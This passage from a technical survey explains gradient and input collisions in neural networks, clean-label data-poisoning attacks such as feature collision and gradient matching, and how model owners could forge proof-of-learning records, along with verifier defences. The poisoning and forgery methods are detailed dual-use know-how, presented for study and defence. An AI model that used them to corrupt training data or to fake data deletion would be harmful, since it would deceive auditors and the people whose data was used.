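The pseudoinverse discards any part of $g_j$ that the other gradients can't reproduce. This is a problem when those gradients don't span the whole space, which always happens when a model has more weights than there are examples. If the only other gradient is $(1,0)$, the gradient $(0,1)$ scores zero, even though it is as distinctive as a gradient can be.

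For large models, $S$ is also too big to invert, so Abdelghafar and colleagues keep only its diagonal in their experiments. The resulting score compares the size of each entry with the size of the same entry in other gradients, but ignores how the entries vary together. If the other gradients are two copies of $(1,1)$, then $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both score 1, even though the first duplicates the other gradients and the second is orthogonal to them.

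The simplified score was still useful. Abdelghafar and colleagues computed it with a small model, removed the highest-scoring examples and trained a larger model on the rest. An attack meant to identify training examples then did little better than guessing. The models were also more accurate than those trained with DP-SGD, a standard method that limits each example's gradient and adds noise. In a test on face photographs, removing the highest-scoring picture made it much harder to reconstruct that person's face from the model, and accuracy fell from 95.31% to 94.15%.

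## When an input collision is also a gradient collision

To build gradient collisions, Suliman and colleagues replaced each input with one that has the same first-layer activations, then made the remaining differences in the gradients cancel across the minibatch. They needed the second step because two colliding inputs usually have different gradients, even with the same label. Backpropagation, which computes gradients from the last layer back to the first, shows where the difference arises.

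### Layer by layer

Take a chain of fully connected ReLU layers and let subscripts number the layers. Layer $i$ receives $h_{i-1}$, outputs $h_i$ and has the error vector $\delta_i$, with $h_0 = x$. The earlier gradient formulas for the first layer hold for every layer:

$$\nabla_{W_i}\ell = \delta_i h_{i-1}^\top, \qquad \nabla_{c_i}\ell = \delta_i.$$

The output layer's error vector depends only on the logits and the label. For a hidden layer, backpropagation computes

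$$\delta_i = (W_{i+1}^\top \delta_{i+1}) \odot [h_i > 0],$$

where the bracket is a vector with 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Suppose two inputs $x$ and $x'$ have the same label and their activations first coincide at a hidden layer $k$. All later activations are then equal, and so are the logits, the loss and the output error. Going backwards, the error vectors stay equal down to layer $k$. This holds even if ReLU caused the collision and some pre-activations at layer $k$ differ, because those units are inactive for both inputs and have zero error. The inputs to layer $k$ are different, so its weight gradients differ by

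$$\delta_k\,(h'_{k-1} - h_{k-1})^\top.$$

Below layer $k$, different units may be active for the two inputs, so the error vectors can differ too.

| Layer | Incoming activations | Error vector and bias gradient | Weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| After $k$ | equal | equal | equal |
| $k$ | different | equal | different unless $\delta_k = 0$ |
| Before $k$ | different | may differ | usually different |

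The difference at layer $k$ has length $\|\delta_k\|\,\|h'_{k-1} - h_{k-1}\|$. The incoming activations differ by assumption, so this length is zero only if the error vector is zero. An input collision with equal labels therefore gives different gradients whenever layer $k$ is trainable and has a nonzero error vector. This agrees with Suliman and colleagues' result that single examples with the same gradient are normally the same example.

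If only the logits coincide, $k$ is the output layer. The output biases have the same gradients, the output weights have different gradients unless the error is zero, and the gradients of all hidden layers may differ. In an approximate collision, a unit whose pre-activation is close to zero can be active for one input and inactive for the other, so a tiny difference in activations can switch an entry of the error vector on or off.

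### One training step on a colliding pair

The inputs $(1,2,0)$ and $(3,4,-2)$ from the earlier kernel example both have pre-activations $(1,2)$. Suppose the network has output weights $(1,1)$ and no biases, both inputs have the target 2, and the loss is half the squared error. The network outputs 3 for both inputs, so the error is 1 for each.

| | Input $(1,2,0)$ | Input $(3,4,-2)$ |
|---|---|---|
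| First-layer activations | $(1,2)$ | $(1,2)$ |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient of the output weights | $(1,2)$ | $(1,2)$ |
| First-layer error vector | $(1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| Each row of the first-layer gradient | $(1,2,0)$ | $(3,4,-2)$ |

With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the first input changes the first-layer matrix to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.2 & 1 \\ -0.1 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pre-activations are now $(0.5, 1.5)$ for the first input and $(-0.1, 0.9)$ for the second. They differ by 0.6 in each unit, so the inputs no longer collide.

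The same calculation works for any kernel vector. If $v = x' - x$ satisfies $Wv = 0$ and the network takes a step on some training input $u$ with first-layer error $\delta$, then

$$(W - \eta\,\delta u^\top)\,v = -\eta\,(u \cdot v)\,\delta.$$

Here $u = (1,2,0)$ and $v = (2,2,-2)$, so $u \cdot v = 6$, which gives the 0.6. The pair keeps colliding only if $u$ is perpendicular to $v$ or the error is zero.

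The new matrix still has three inputs and two outputs, so it still has a nontrivial kernel, which now consists of the multiples of $(1,1,-0.7)$. The input $(1,2,0)$ no longer collides with $(3,4,-2)$, but it now collides with $(3,4,-1.4)$. Training can separate particular pairs of inputs, but it does not make the layer injective.

### Frozen layers, zero errors and different labels

Developers often freeze the early layers of a network, keeping those weights fixed and training only the later ones. If they freeze all layers up to $k$, two inputs that collide at layer $k$ and have the same label give the same update to every trainable weight. In the example, both inputs give the output weights the gradient $(1,2)$. The frozen layers never change, so the inputs still collide at every later step.

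Zero error also makes the gradients equal. If both inputs in the example had the target 3, all their gradients would be zero. The gradients of any other perfectly fitted input would also be zero, whether or not it collides with them. With softmax and cross-entropy, the output error is never exactly zero, but it can be very small. If the correct class has a probability of 0.999, the output error vector's length is at most about 0.0014. Suliman and colleagues found that examples with a low loss were easier to replace in a training record, since their small gradients barely affect the average.

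A hidden layer's error can be exactly zero, as in the earlier case of two inputs that turn off every ReLU unit in a layer. If these inputs have the same label, they form both an input collision and a gradient collision.

Two inputs with different labels have different gradients even if they share every activation. With softmax, cross-entropy and one-hot labels, if two inputs have the same logits but different labels, their output error vectors are $\sqrt2$ apart, and so are their output-bias gradients. In the example, changing the second input's target to 4 changes its error to $-1$ and its output-weight gradient to $(-1,-2)$, the negative of the first input's.

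In a minibatch, the differences in the first-layer gradients can also cancel. Suppose a minibatch contains the first input and $(2,1,0)$, which has target 2, pre-activations $(2,1)$ and the same error of 1. Moving the first input by $(2,2,-2)$ and the second by $(-2,-2,2)$ gives $(3,4,-2)$ and $(0,-1,2)$. Each new input collides with the one it replaced, and the sum of the two inputs is still $(3,3,0)$. The two minibatches have the same gradient in both layers, but their gradients differ after one step at a learning rate of 0.1.

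### Poisoning through shared activations

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the resulting network makes errors the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the network misclassify one chosen test image. The simplest way would be to put that image into the training set with the wrong label, but anyone checking the labels would notice.

The feature collisions of Shafahi and colleagues avoid this problem because the poison is a dog picture, correctly labeled "dog", that has the activations of a particular fish picture. If the developer trains only the last layer, the poison gives nearly the same gradient as the fish picture would with the label "dog", so training on either has almost the same effect. Once the last layer classifies the poison as a dog, it will usually classify the fish as a dog too.

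In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues tested this by training a new last layer on an existing InceptionV3 network, using 900 dogs and 900 fish from ImageNet plus one poison. They repeated the experiment for each of 1,099 test images, and the attack succeeded every time. The network assigned the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%, while its overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. They attribute the 100% success rate partly to the small training set. With 2,048 trainable weights and 1,801 images, the last layer could fit every image, including the poison.

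The attack was much less effective when all layers were trainable. Shafahi and colleagues tried it on a small AlexNet they had already trained on CIFAR-10. A poison frog started with nearly the same activations as the target airplane, but retraining changed the early layers and moved the frog back among the other frogs, while the airplane stayed among the airplanes. The boundary between the classes hardly moved, whereas it had rotated by 23 degrees on average with frozen layers.

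For example, suppose the small network above trains on a minibatch containing $(1,2,0)$ with target 2 and $(3,4,-2)$ with target 4. Their gradients for the output weights cancel, so the last layer doesn't change. In the first layer, each row of the average gradient is $(-1,-1,1)$. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step changes the outputs from 3 and 3 to 3.3 and 3.9, so the network has begun to separate the two inputs. If the first layer were frozen, the two outputs would stay equal throughout training. In an actual attack, the target image is not in the training set, but other images of its class are, and they have similar activations and the opposite label.

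Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the target into each poison at 30% opacity to keep the poisons close to the target during retraining. They also used many poisons made from different images, because the network then had to separate all of them from the target. With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. Retraining moved the target's activations over to the other class, while the final boundary still barely moved.

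### Poisoning through aligned gradients

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, aimed to imitate the mislabeled target's gradient in every layer. They took $P$ training images that already had the label $y'$ that they wanted the target $x^t$ to receive, and looked for small changes that turn them into poisons $p_1, \dots, p_P$ with

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y') \approx \frac1P \sum_{i=1}^P \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(p_i), y').$$

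If this held at all the weights the network passes through during training, every step on the poisons would also teach the network the wrong label for the target. Geiping and colleagues consider this infeasible because the size of gradients varies so much during training. They therefore match only the direction. Writing $g_t$ for the gradient on the left and $g_p$ for the average on the right, they minimise

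$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

at the weights of one network that they have already trained on clean data. This is a weaker condition than a gradient collision. The gradients $(1,2)$ and $(10,20)$ are perfectly aligned, although a step on the second is ten times as long. For some small, thin networks, Geiping and colleagues found that minimising the squared distance between the gradients, which does aim for a collision, worked better.

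Alignment can be enough because a small step along $-g$, where $g$ is the training gradient, changes the loss on the mislabeled target by about $-\eta\, g \cdot g_t$. If $g$ points even partly in the direction of $g_t$, this makes the wrong label more likely. Geiping and colleagues prove that the loss on the target falls at every step if the alignment stays positive and the steps are small enough. The attack optimises alignment at only one set of weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee success against a new network. But in an experiment with a ResNet-18, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, while on clean data it became negative after an early phase.

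The researchers also tested the feature collision objective of Shafahi and colleagues in their own procedure, to compare it with gradient matching under otherwise equal conditions. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained new networks from random weights. For a ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases and feature collision in 1.25%. When they used a network with only six layers and permitted larger changes, the rates were 86.25% and 52.5%. Feature collisions can therefore work without frozen layers, but their success depends much more on the network than that of gradient matching does.

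On ImageNet, changing 0.05% of the images by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 made 80% of attacks on a new ResNet-18 succeed. The poisoned images did not cluster around the target in feature space, so methods that look for unusual activations did little better than guessing. The attack matched gradients without producing the input collisions that such methods might detect.

### What later tests found

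Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, showed how much the early results depended on the experimental setup. They repeated one of the experiments by Shafahi and colleagues and got a success rate of 92%. The rate fell to 51% when they used a more common optimiser and randomly flipped and cropped the training images. In the original setup, it was only 7% when the goal was to misclassify a mirror image of the target. Some poisons that were supposed to look normal were visibly distorted, including an unrecognisable image of a cat.

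They then compared attacks under the same rules, which allowed no pixel to change by more than 8 levels out of 255. The frozen networks were trained on different images than the last layer was, and the attacker knew the frozen weights. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, frozen layers | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, frozen layers | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
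|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 1.33 | 49 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 0.67 | 14 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 2.33 | 100 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | 26 | not tested | 32 |

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduced the Convex Polytope attack. A poison made to collide with the target in one network may not collide with it in another, so the attack surrounds the target's activations with those of several poisons instead of placing each poison at the target's activations. The activations that a linear last layer assigns to one class form a convex set, so if all the surrounding poisons are in that set, the target is too. Bullseye Polytope refines this attack.

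On CIFAR-10, the results fit the explanation that shared activations are useful mainly when the early layers are frozen. On TinyImageNet, however, Bullseye Polytope did better than gradient matching even though all layers were trainable. The evidence for this ranking is weak, since Schwarzschild and colleagues ran only 25 trials in that setting, with 11 successes for Bullseye Polytope and 8 for gradient matching. Still, the successes show that attacks on activations can sometimes work when all layers are trained.

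Success rates also vary widely between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried gradient matching on 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10, testing every wrong class for each picture. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67% of the combinations of picture and class, and less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them. Pictures that clean networks classified correctly throughout training tended to be harder to poison. To predict the difficulty for each wrong class, they measured how long a single step along the mislabeled target's gradient must be to change the prediction. Gradient matching imitates this gradient, so a target that needs a long step should be hard to poison, and their experiments support this.

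Filtering may also work better than the 2020 results suggested. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares each training image with a small set of images that experts have verified as clean or poisoned, using a separate network trained to place similar images close together. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons from feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. At most 5% of attacks still succeeded. However, the defender must already have some confirmed poisons, which are hard to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind.

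### The two kinds compared

The table assumes fully connected networks in which all layers are trainable, except where it mentions frozen ones.

| | Input collision | Gradient collision |
|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | The weights | The weights and the loss function |
| What may be chosen | Two inputs | Two minibatches, including their labels |
| Size of the output | One number per unit of the chosen layer, or one per class for logits | One number per trainable weight or bias, for example 61,706 for a small convolutional network |
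| Role of labels | None | They help determine the error, so different labels can separate inputs with equal logits |
| Effect of batch size | None, because the definition compares single inputs | Single examples with nonzero first-layer error and one-hot labels can't collide, but larger minibatches can because differences may cancel |
| After another training step | The pair usually stops colliding, unless the layers up to the collision are frozen | The same two minibatches usually have different gradients |
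| Consequence | The network can't distinguish the inputs from that layer on | The next weights don't reveal which minibatch the developer used |

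## Forged training records and how a verifier detects them

Suppose a photographer suspects that a company trained a model on her pictures without permission, and the company denies it. The model's weights can't settle the dispute, because different minibatches with the same gradient lead to the same weights. A complete record of the training run may not settle it either, because the company could have replaced every minibatch that contained her pictures with another that gives the same update. In hashing terms, the company would need a second preimage for each of those training steps.

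### Proof of learning

Jia and colleagues introduced *proof of learning* in 2021 for disputes about who trained a model. During training, the developer keeps an execution trace with the checkpoints, the minibatch for each step, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads the checkpoint $\theta_t$, repeats the step on the recorded minibatch, and measures how far the result is from the recorded $\theta_{t+1}$. The verifier accepts the trace if the distance at every step is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which allows for reproduction error.

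A thief who has copied only the final weights would have to invent a sequence of checkpoints that leads to them. Jia and colleagues considered this at least as hard as training the model. Thudi and colleagues point out that the owner is in a much better position, because the owner already has every genuine checkpoint. To hide some of the training data, the owner can keep the checkpoints and replace only the minibatches that contained that data.

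An owner could use such a forgery to answer a membership inference attack, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training set. The owner would respond with a valid trace in which the example never appears. The owner could also use a forgery to fake a deletion. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, and the most reliable way to erase it from a model is to retrain without it, which is expensive. With a forged trace, the owner could leave the model unchanged and claim to have retrained it.

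Thudi and colleagues compare the trained model to a castle built from bricks that friends have lent. If two friends lent identical bricks and only one was used, the builder can give the unused brick to the friend whose brick is in the castle and leave the castle alone. The researchers conclude that neither the final weights nor the sequence of checkpoints can prove that data was deleted, so an auditor has to verify which procedure the model's owner ran.

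### The forging game

Suliman and colleagues turn the problem into a game between an adversary and a verifier:

1. The verifier trains a model, records the trace, and picks a random step $t$.
2. The adversary sees the trace and the dataset and returns a minibatch $B'_t$.
3. The verifier rejects $B'_t$ if it is the original minibatch or contains an invalid example, such as an image with a pixel value above 255.
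4. Otherwise, the verifier performs the step with $B'_t$ on their own hardware and accepts if the new weights are within $\varepsilon$ of the recorded $\theta_{t+1}$.

A forgery is called stealthy if the verifier cannot tell its approximation error from reproduction error. The approximation error is the distance between the recorded weights and the weights produced by the forged minibatch.

Winning the game is easier than denying that a particular example was used. In the game, the adversary forges only one step and can replace whichever example is easiest. A denial requires removing the example in question from every step that used it, usually one step per epoch (a full pass through the training data).

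### From reordered data to forged minibatches

The idea of imitating a gradient with other data came from an attack that changes only the order of the training examples. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker who controls this order can slow training down, stop it, or teach the model behaviour that isn't in the data. The attacker chooses examples whose average gradient approximates a desired one. Thudi and colleagues used the same idea to imitate a training step that had already happened.

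To remove an example $x^*$ from a training step, a forger draws a pool of other examples from the dataset, forms $M$ random minibatches from the pool, and keeps the one whose update comes closest to the recorded checkpoint. This takes $M$ gradient computations per forged step. The example appears once per epoch, so removing it from a run of $N$ epochs takes $NM$ gradient computations.

They tested this on LeNet5, a small convolutional network, with MNIST digits and a learning rate of 0.01. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the error was about $10^{-6}$. When they restricted the search to 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$. Minibatch size had the largest effect on the error, while swapping single examples in the best minibatch reduced it only slightly.

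Their theorem explains why. At fixed weights, let $\mu$ be the average update over all possible examples and $\sigma^2$ the sum of the variances of its entries. Averaging over $b$ independent examples divides the variance by $b$, so Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big(\|g(B) - \mu\| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $g(B)$ is the update from minibatch $B$. Two minibatches that are both within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. For any fixed positive tolerance, nearly all sufficiently large minibatches can therefore replace one another. But the bound also suggests that large minibatches are an expensive way to reach high accuracy, since a tolerance ten times smaller needs a minibatch a hundred times larger.

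Thudi and colleagues extend this to whole traces and conclude that, for every positive tolerance, some datasets can be forged from entirely different data. The result assumes that the owner can choose the batch size and keep drawing new examples, and the forged dataset is an enlarged version of the original. It doesn't show that someone with an existing trace and minibatches of 64 can meet whatever tolerance a verifier chooses.

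Later, Kong and colleagues made the search more efficient and used it to refute membership inference, and Zhang and colleagues changed it to replace each unwanted example with its nearest neighbour in the same class. According to Suliman and colleagues, both attacks had errors similar to the original search's, and all three teams assumed these errors were small enough to pass for hardware noise but did not measure that noise. However, Thudi and colleagues left open what tolerance was right and warned that their forgeries might fail under some verification schemes.

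### Requiring an exact match

Baluta and colleagues argue that a verifier has no reason to accept any error. Training is deterministic if the random seeds, software and hardware are the same, so the verifier can reproduce an honest trace bit for bit. They therefore ask whether an exact forgery exists when the owner may use only examples from the disclosed dataset.

Let $g_1, \dots, g_m$ be the gradients of the $m$ examples at some checkpoint. If two minibatches of the same size have the same gradient, subtracting one sum from the other gives

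$$\sum_{i=1}^m z_i\, g_i = 0, \qquad z_i \in \{-1, 0, 1\}.$$

Here $z_i$ is $1$ if only the original minibatch contains example $i$, $-1$ if only the forged one does, and $0$ otherwise. Searching directly for such $z_i$ leads to integer programming and lattice problems, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

Baluta and colleagues avoid the search by looking only at whether numbers are odd or even. They write each gradient entry in fixed-point form, with a set number of binary digits after the point, so every entry is a whole multiple of the smallest unit. Adding a number and subtracting it have the same effect on whether a total is odd or even, so if the equation above holds, an even number of the examples with nonzero $z_i$ must have an odd gradient entry for each weight.

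The check keeps only the last bit of each entry and puts these bits in a matrix with one column per example. Gaussian elimination, with the rule $1 + 1 = 0$, then determines whether any set of columns adds up to zero. If none does, the matrix has full rank and no forgery exists. If one does, the check is inconclusive. For example, the gradients $(1,1)$ and $(3,1)$ are different, but all their entries are odd, so their columns are identical.

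| Network and dataset | Weights and biases | Checkpoints tested | Average time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, MNIST | 61,706 | 25 | 23 seconds |
| ResNet-mini, CIFAR-10 | 1,487,370 | 25 | 1,291 seconds |
| VGG-mini, CIFAR-10 | 5,742,986 | 5 | 9,588 seconds |

With 26 binary digits after the point, the check ruled out forgery at all 55 checkpoints, as expected if the last bits behaved like coin flips. Each LeNet5 check covered 25,600 examples (400 candidate minibatches of 64). For 25,600 random columns of 61,706 bits each, the probability that any set of them adds up to zero is below $2^{-36{,}000}$. Exact collisions are very unlikely to occur by accident because a gradient has many more entries than there are examples.

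At five LeNet5 checkpoints, the check was inconclusive with 13 or fewer digits of precision and conclusive at all five with 21 or more. Thirteen digits correspond to steps of about $10^{-4}$ in each entry, so the check doesn't exclude approximate forgeries of roughly that size. Existing attacks produce errors in this range.

The proof also requires the dataset to have fewer examples than the network has weights and biases, and no exact duplicates, since swapping one copy for the other is a perfect forgery. The theorem strictly applies only to training in fixed-point arithmetic, but Baluta and colleagues trained in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and converted the gradients afterwards. They didn't test all 60,000 MNIST images at once, though the check was still conclusive for LeNet5 with 51,200.

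In discussing related work, Baluta and colleagues describe inputs with the same activations or logits as collisions at inference time. They classify forging as a second-preimage problem that arises during training.

### What the owner has already disclosed

Baluta and colleagues also consider a dispute like the photographer's. An owner publishes a model and says it was trained on dataset $D_1$. A claimant believes the real dataset was $D_1$ plus her example $x$. The owner then releases a trace that uses only $D_1$, and a third party replays it successfully. Both an honest owner and one who had forged the steps that used $x$ would pass this test.

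Whether the rank check can tell these cases apart depends on what the owner disclosed at the start. If the owner published all the checkpoints and named $D_1$, they can still choose only the minibatches from $D_1$, and the check covers this. If the owner published only the final weights, they can later invent other checkpoints, training settings and examples, and the check offers no protection.

Even in the first case, the verifier has to choose the right data and steps. The check must include the gradient of $x$, because the claim is about minibatches that contained it. It must also cover a step that used $x$, but the verifier doesn't know which steps did. If training uses every example once per epoch, checking every step of one epoch is enough. At the speeds in the table, this would take about six hours for LeNet5 and 87 days for VGG-mini on one machine, though the verifier could check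 different steps in parallel.

### Small errors that grow

Another argument against tolerating errors is that they eventually grow. Baluta and colleagues replaced one step with an approximate forgery and continued training from the resulting weights on the original data. For LeNet5 and ResNet-mini, the distance from the original run grew over the next 3,000 steps. For VGG-mini, it shrank at first and exceeded its initial value only after about 8,000 steps.

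Rounding alone had a similar effect. Adding the gradients of the same 1,024 examples in 1,000 different orders gave 1,000 different sums. Baluta and colleagues took pairs of sums whose largest difference in any entry was below $5 \times 10^{-14}$ and trained both versions on identical data. The largest difference between the weights was 0.0003 to 0.002 after one further epoch and 0.003 to 0.006 after five.

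This growth doesn't happen for every model. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that replacing one training example can leave the final weights almost unchanged if the loss is strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere, like a bowl). This requires small enough learning rates and a replacement whose gradient stays close to the original's whenever it is used. The final weights then differ by less than the initial gap between the two gradients. The losses of neural networks usually aren't strongly convex. Dixit and colleagues give an example with one weight and a loss with two valleys, where replacing the first of 20 inputs moved the result from $-2$ to $2$.

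The divergence experiment is a weak argument against tolerance in proof of learning. A forger keeps the genuine checkpoints rather than continuing training from the forged result, and the verifier starts each step from a recorded checkpoint, so errors can't build up from step to step. They would build up if the verifier replayed the entire run from the initial weights, but this would also happen with an honest trace replayed on different hardware.

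### How large honest errors are

Suliman and colleagues measured reproduction errors so that a verifier could base the tolerance on data. They trained four small networks with a learning rate of 0.01, recomputed every step ten times from the recorded checkpoint, and reported the largest distance. The order of additions varies between runs largely because graphics software tries several versions of an operation and uses the fastest.

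With 32-bit training, the largest error for any network was about $10^{-6}$. LeNet's largest error was about $10^{-8}$ with minibatches of 100. Neither batch size nor network size had much effect. Mixed-precision training, which does part of the arithmetic in a 16-bit format, gave larger errors. This was especially true with bfloat16, which keeps fewer digits than float16.

| Network and dataset | Weights and biases | Largest error, float16 | Largest error, bfloat16 |
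|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Adult (tabular data) | 1,601 | $4.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| LeNet, MNIST | 61,706 | $9.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Transformer, IMDB (text) | 657,758 | $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | not reported |
| VGGmini, CIFAR-10 | 5,742,986 | $7.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The errors also depend on the hardware. The next table shows the 32-bit errors for LeNet with minibatches of 100 on two graphics processors, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. Deterministic mode fixes the order of operations on a given processor.

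| | Same processor | Different processor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mode | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Deterministic mode | 0 | $10^{-6}$ |

Suliman and colleagues then ran the existing forging attacks on the recorded traces. When the attacks had to replace the whole minibatch, their errors were at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error for every network in 32-bit and float16 training, and about 100 times the largest reproduction error in bfloat16 training. A verifier who had measured the reproduction error would easily detect all of these forgeries.

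For LeNet in 32-bit training, this means forging errors of at least about $10^{-4}$. Thudi and colleagues had reported errors of about $10^{-6}$ for a similar network with minibatches of 1,000, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The difference matters because a verifier who has to accept errors of $10^{-6}$, for lack of the original processor, might accept a forgery with the smaller error.

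Replacing a single example is much easier, because it changes the weights by only $\eta/b$ times the difference between the old and new gradients. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, the two gradients can differ by up to 0.0001 in a minibatch of 100 and up to 0.002 in a minibatch of 2,000.

In 32-bit training with minibatches of 2,000, the errors for single examples ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the reproduction error. With bfloat16 and minibatches of 100, the smallest errors were about as large as the reproduction error, or ten times larger. Examples with a low loss were easier to replace, but the pixel distance between images didn't predict the error. To deny using an example, an owner must also forge its appearance in the first epoch, when losses are usually high, and one failed step is enough to expose the forgery.

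### Whether to allow any error

Both groups agree that a careful verifier can detect forgeries made by existing methods, but they disagree about how it should treat small errors.

The argument for zero tolerance is that any tolerance gives a forger something to exploit. Fang and colleagues described an attack that uses a learning rate so small that every step stays within the tolerance, whatever the data. Suliman and colleagues reply that the attacker has to know the tolerance in advance and that such a learning rate would look suspicious. But the attack shows that a small error alone is not evidence that the recorded data produced the step. Baluta and colleagues add that rounding caused differences of only about $10^{-14}$ in their 64-bit experiments, while published forgeries had errors of up to $10^{-3}$.

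A tolerance allows for the errors that honest owners also produce. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that deterministic mode eliminates the error on the same processor, but it gave the largest error in the LeNet comparison when they switched processors. A verifier who sets the tolerance at $10^{-8}$ after testing an RTX 4090 could reject an honest trace from a V100. With zero tolerance, the verifier would reject that trace whenever the two processors round differently. The software that controls these processors is partly secret, so the verifier has to measure the right tolerance and can't calculate it. Suliman and colleagues accept that zero tolerance may be necessary for high-stakes uses such as medical models, but consider it unrealistic in general.

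A verifier who tolerates rounding errors also assumes, without proof, that no one can efficiently construct valid examples with equal gradients. The constructions described earlier match gradients to within rounding errors of about $10^{-7}$. A verifier who demands identical bits would normally reject them, but one who allows for rounding could reject them only because their pixels or labels are invalid. If the assumption is false, someone could forge a record from valid examples, and its errors would look like hardware noise.

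Better control of the hardware could remove much of the disagreement. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh compute at a higher precision than the model needs and round the intermediate results. Two processors then usually round to the same number. When a result is so close to a rounding boundary that they might round it differently, the trainer records the direction and the auditor rounds the same way. This method reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia processor, for a ResNet-50 with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 with 117 million.

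This makes zero tolerance practical for some owners with different hardware, but only if they use the method from the start, because it can't make an old trace reproducible. The extra precision also takes more time. The auditor must limit the recorded rounding decisions to results that are close to a rounding boundary, or a dishonest trainer could use them to adjust the outcome. Exact replay doesn't prevent an owner from inventing the whole trace after publishing only the final weights.

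### How rare a replacement is

The rank check covers replacements from a known dataset. Dixit and colleagues consider replacements from anywhere in the input space and ask how much of that space is suitable. They start with linear regression without a bias and half the squared error as the loss. For a target input $x$ with label $y$ and error $A = w \cdot x - y$, a replacement $z$ with label $t$ has the same gradient if

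$$(w \cdot z - t)\, z = A\,x.$$

If the target's gradient isn't zero, $z$ must be a multiple of $x$. Setting $z = \alpha x$ gives $t = \alpha\,(w\cdot x) - A/\alpha$. The earlier collision between $(1,3)$ with label 2 and $(2,6)$ with label 7 is the case $\alpha = 2$. Only $\alpha$ can vary, so the exact replacements lie on curves, which have no volume. If the model has a bias, the only exact replacement is the original example itself.

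If the gradients may differ by $\varepsilon$, then $z$ only has to point in nearly the same direction as $x$ or its opposite, and the label can vary a little. In $d$ dimensions, such narrow cones occupy a tiny share of the space. Dixit and colleagues prove that among inputs of length at most $R$ and labels between $-R$ and $R$, the share of suitable replacements is at most

$$\frac{d}{d-1}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{R^2},$$

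and that for small $\varepsilon$ it shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^d$. For 784 pixels, halving the tolerance then divides the bound by $2^{784}$. A network with one hidden ReLU layer has similar bounds, multiplied by a factor for the possible patterns of active units.

For smooth losses in general, the volume is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$. Here $r$ is an upper limit on the number of independent directions in which changing the input barely changes the gradient. If the first layer is frozen, for instance, the directions in its kernel count towards $r$, because moving along them leaves every trainable gradient unchanged. The bound is useful only for small tolerances, because its constant grows quickly with $d$. For linear regression, Dixit and colleagues guarantee that the volume vanishes if $\varepsilon$ shrinks slightly faster than $(d+1)^{-2.5}$, which is about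 $6 \times 10^{-8}$ at 784 inputs.

They also extend the bounds to minibatches and show that an example drawn at random from a smooth distribution is very unlikely to be suitable for forgery. They conclude that a forger would have to use unusual data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests.

This may work against artificial examples, but the published attacks select real ones from the same dataset. Collections of photographs often contain several nearly identical shots, and one of them can be a good replacement without looking unusual. A smooth distribution doesn't represent such clusters well, so the small volume is weak evidence about whether a given dataset contains a suitable replacement. The rank check applies only to real examples and covers only exact matches.

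### Choosing minibatches at random

A verifier can also stop the owner from choosing minibatches. *zkUnlearner* builds on zero-knowledge proofs of training, which let a trainer prove that they computed each gradient step correctly on a fixed dataset without revealing the data or the model. After a deletion request, the trainer retrains without the deleted data and publishes a new proof. But the trainer can still compute each step correctly on carefully selected minibatches, so the proof alone doesn't prevent forging.

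*zkUnlearner* therefore selects the minibatches with a verifiable random function, a cryptographic function whose output looks random and comes with a proof that the trainer computed it correctly. The function determines which minibatch to use, so the trainer can't search through hundreds for the best match. The trainer must commit to the function's secret key in advance, or they could try many keys instead.

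Random selection doesn't help if the remaining data contains an example with almost the same gradient as the deleted one. As a second defence, the trainer must prove in zero knowledge how similar each selected example's update is to the deleted example's update. Examples whose updates are too similar are flagged as suspicious.

A flagged example may be a copy that the trainer kept to get around the deletion, or it may belong to someone else who agreed to its use. In the second case, training on it is legitimate, even though the model keeps most of what it learned from the deleted example. A gradient comparison can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't settle what should happen to the flagged example. *zkUnlearner* also can't check a model trained before the system was in place.

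### Large models

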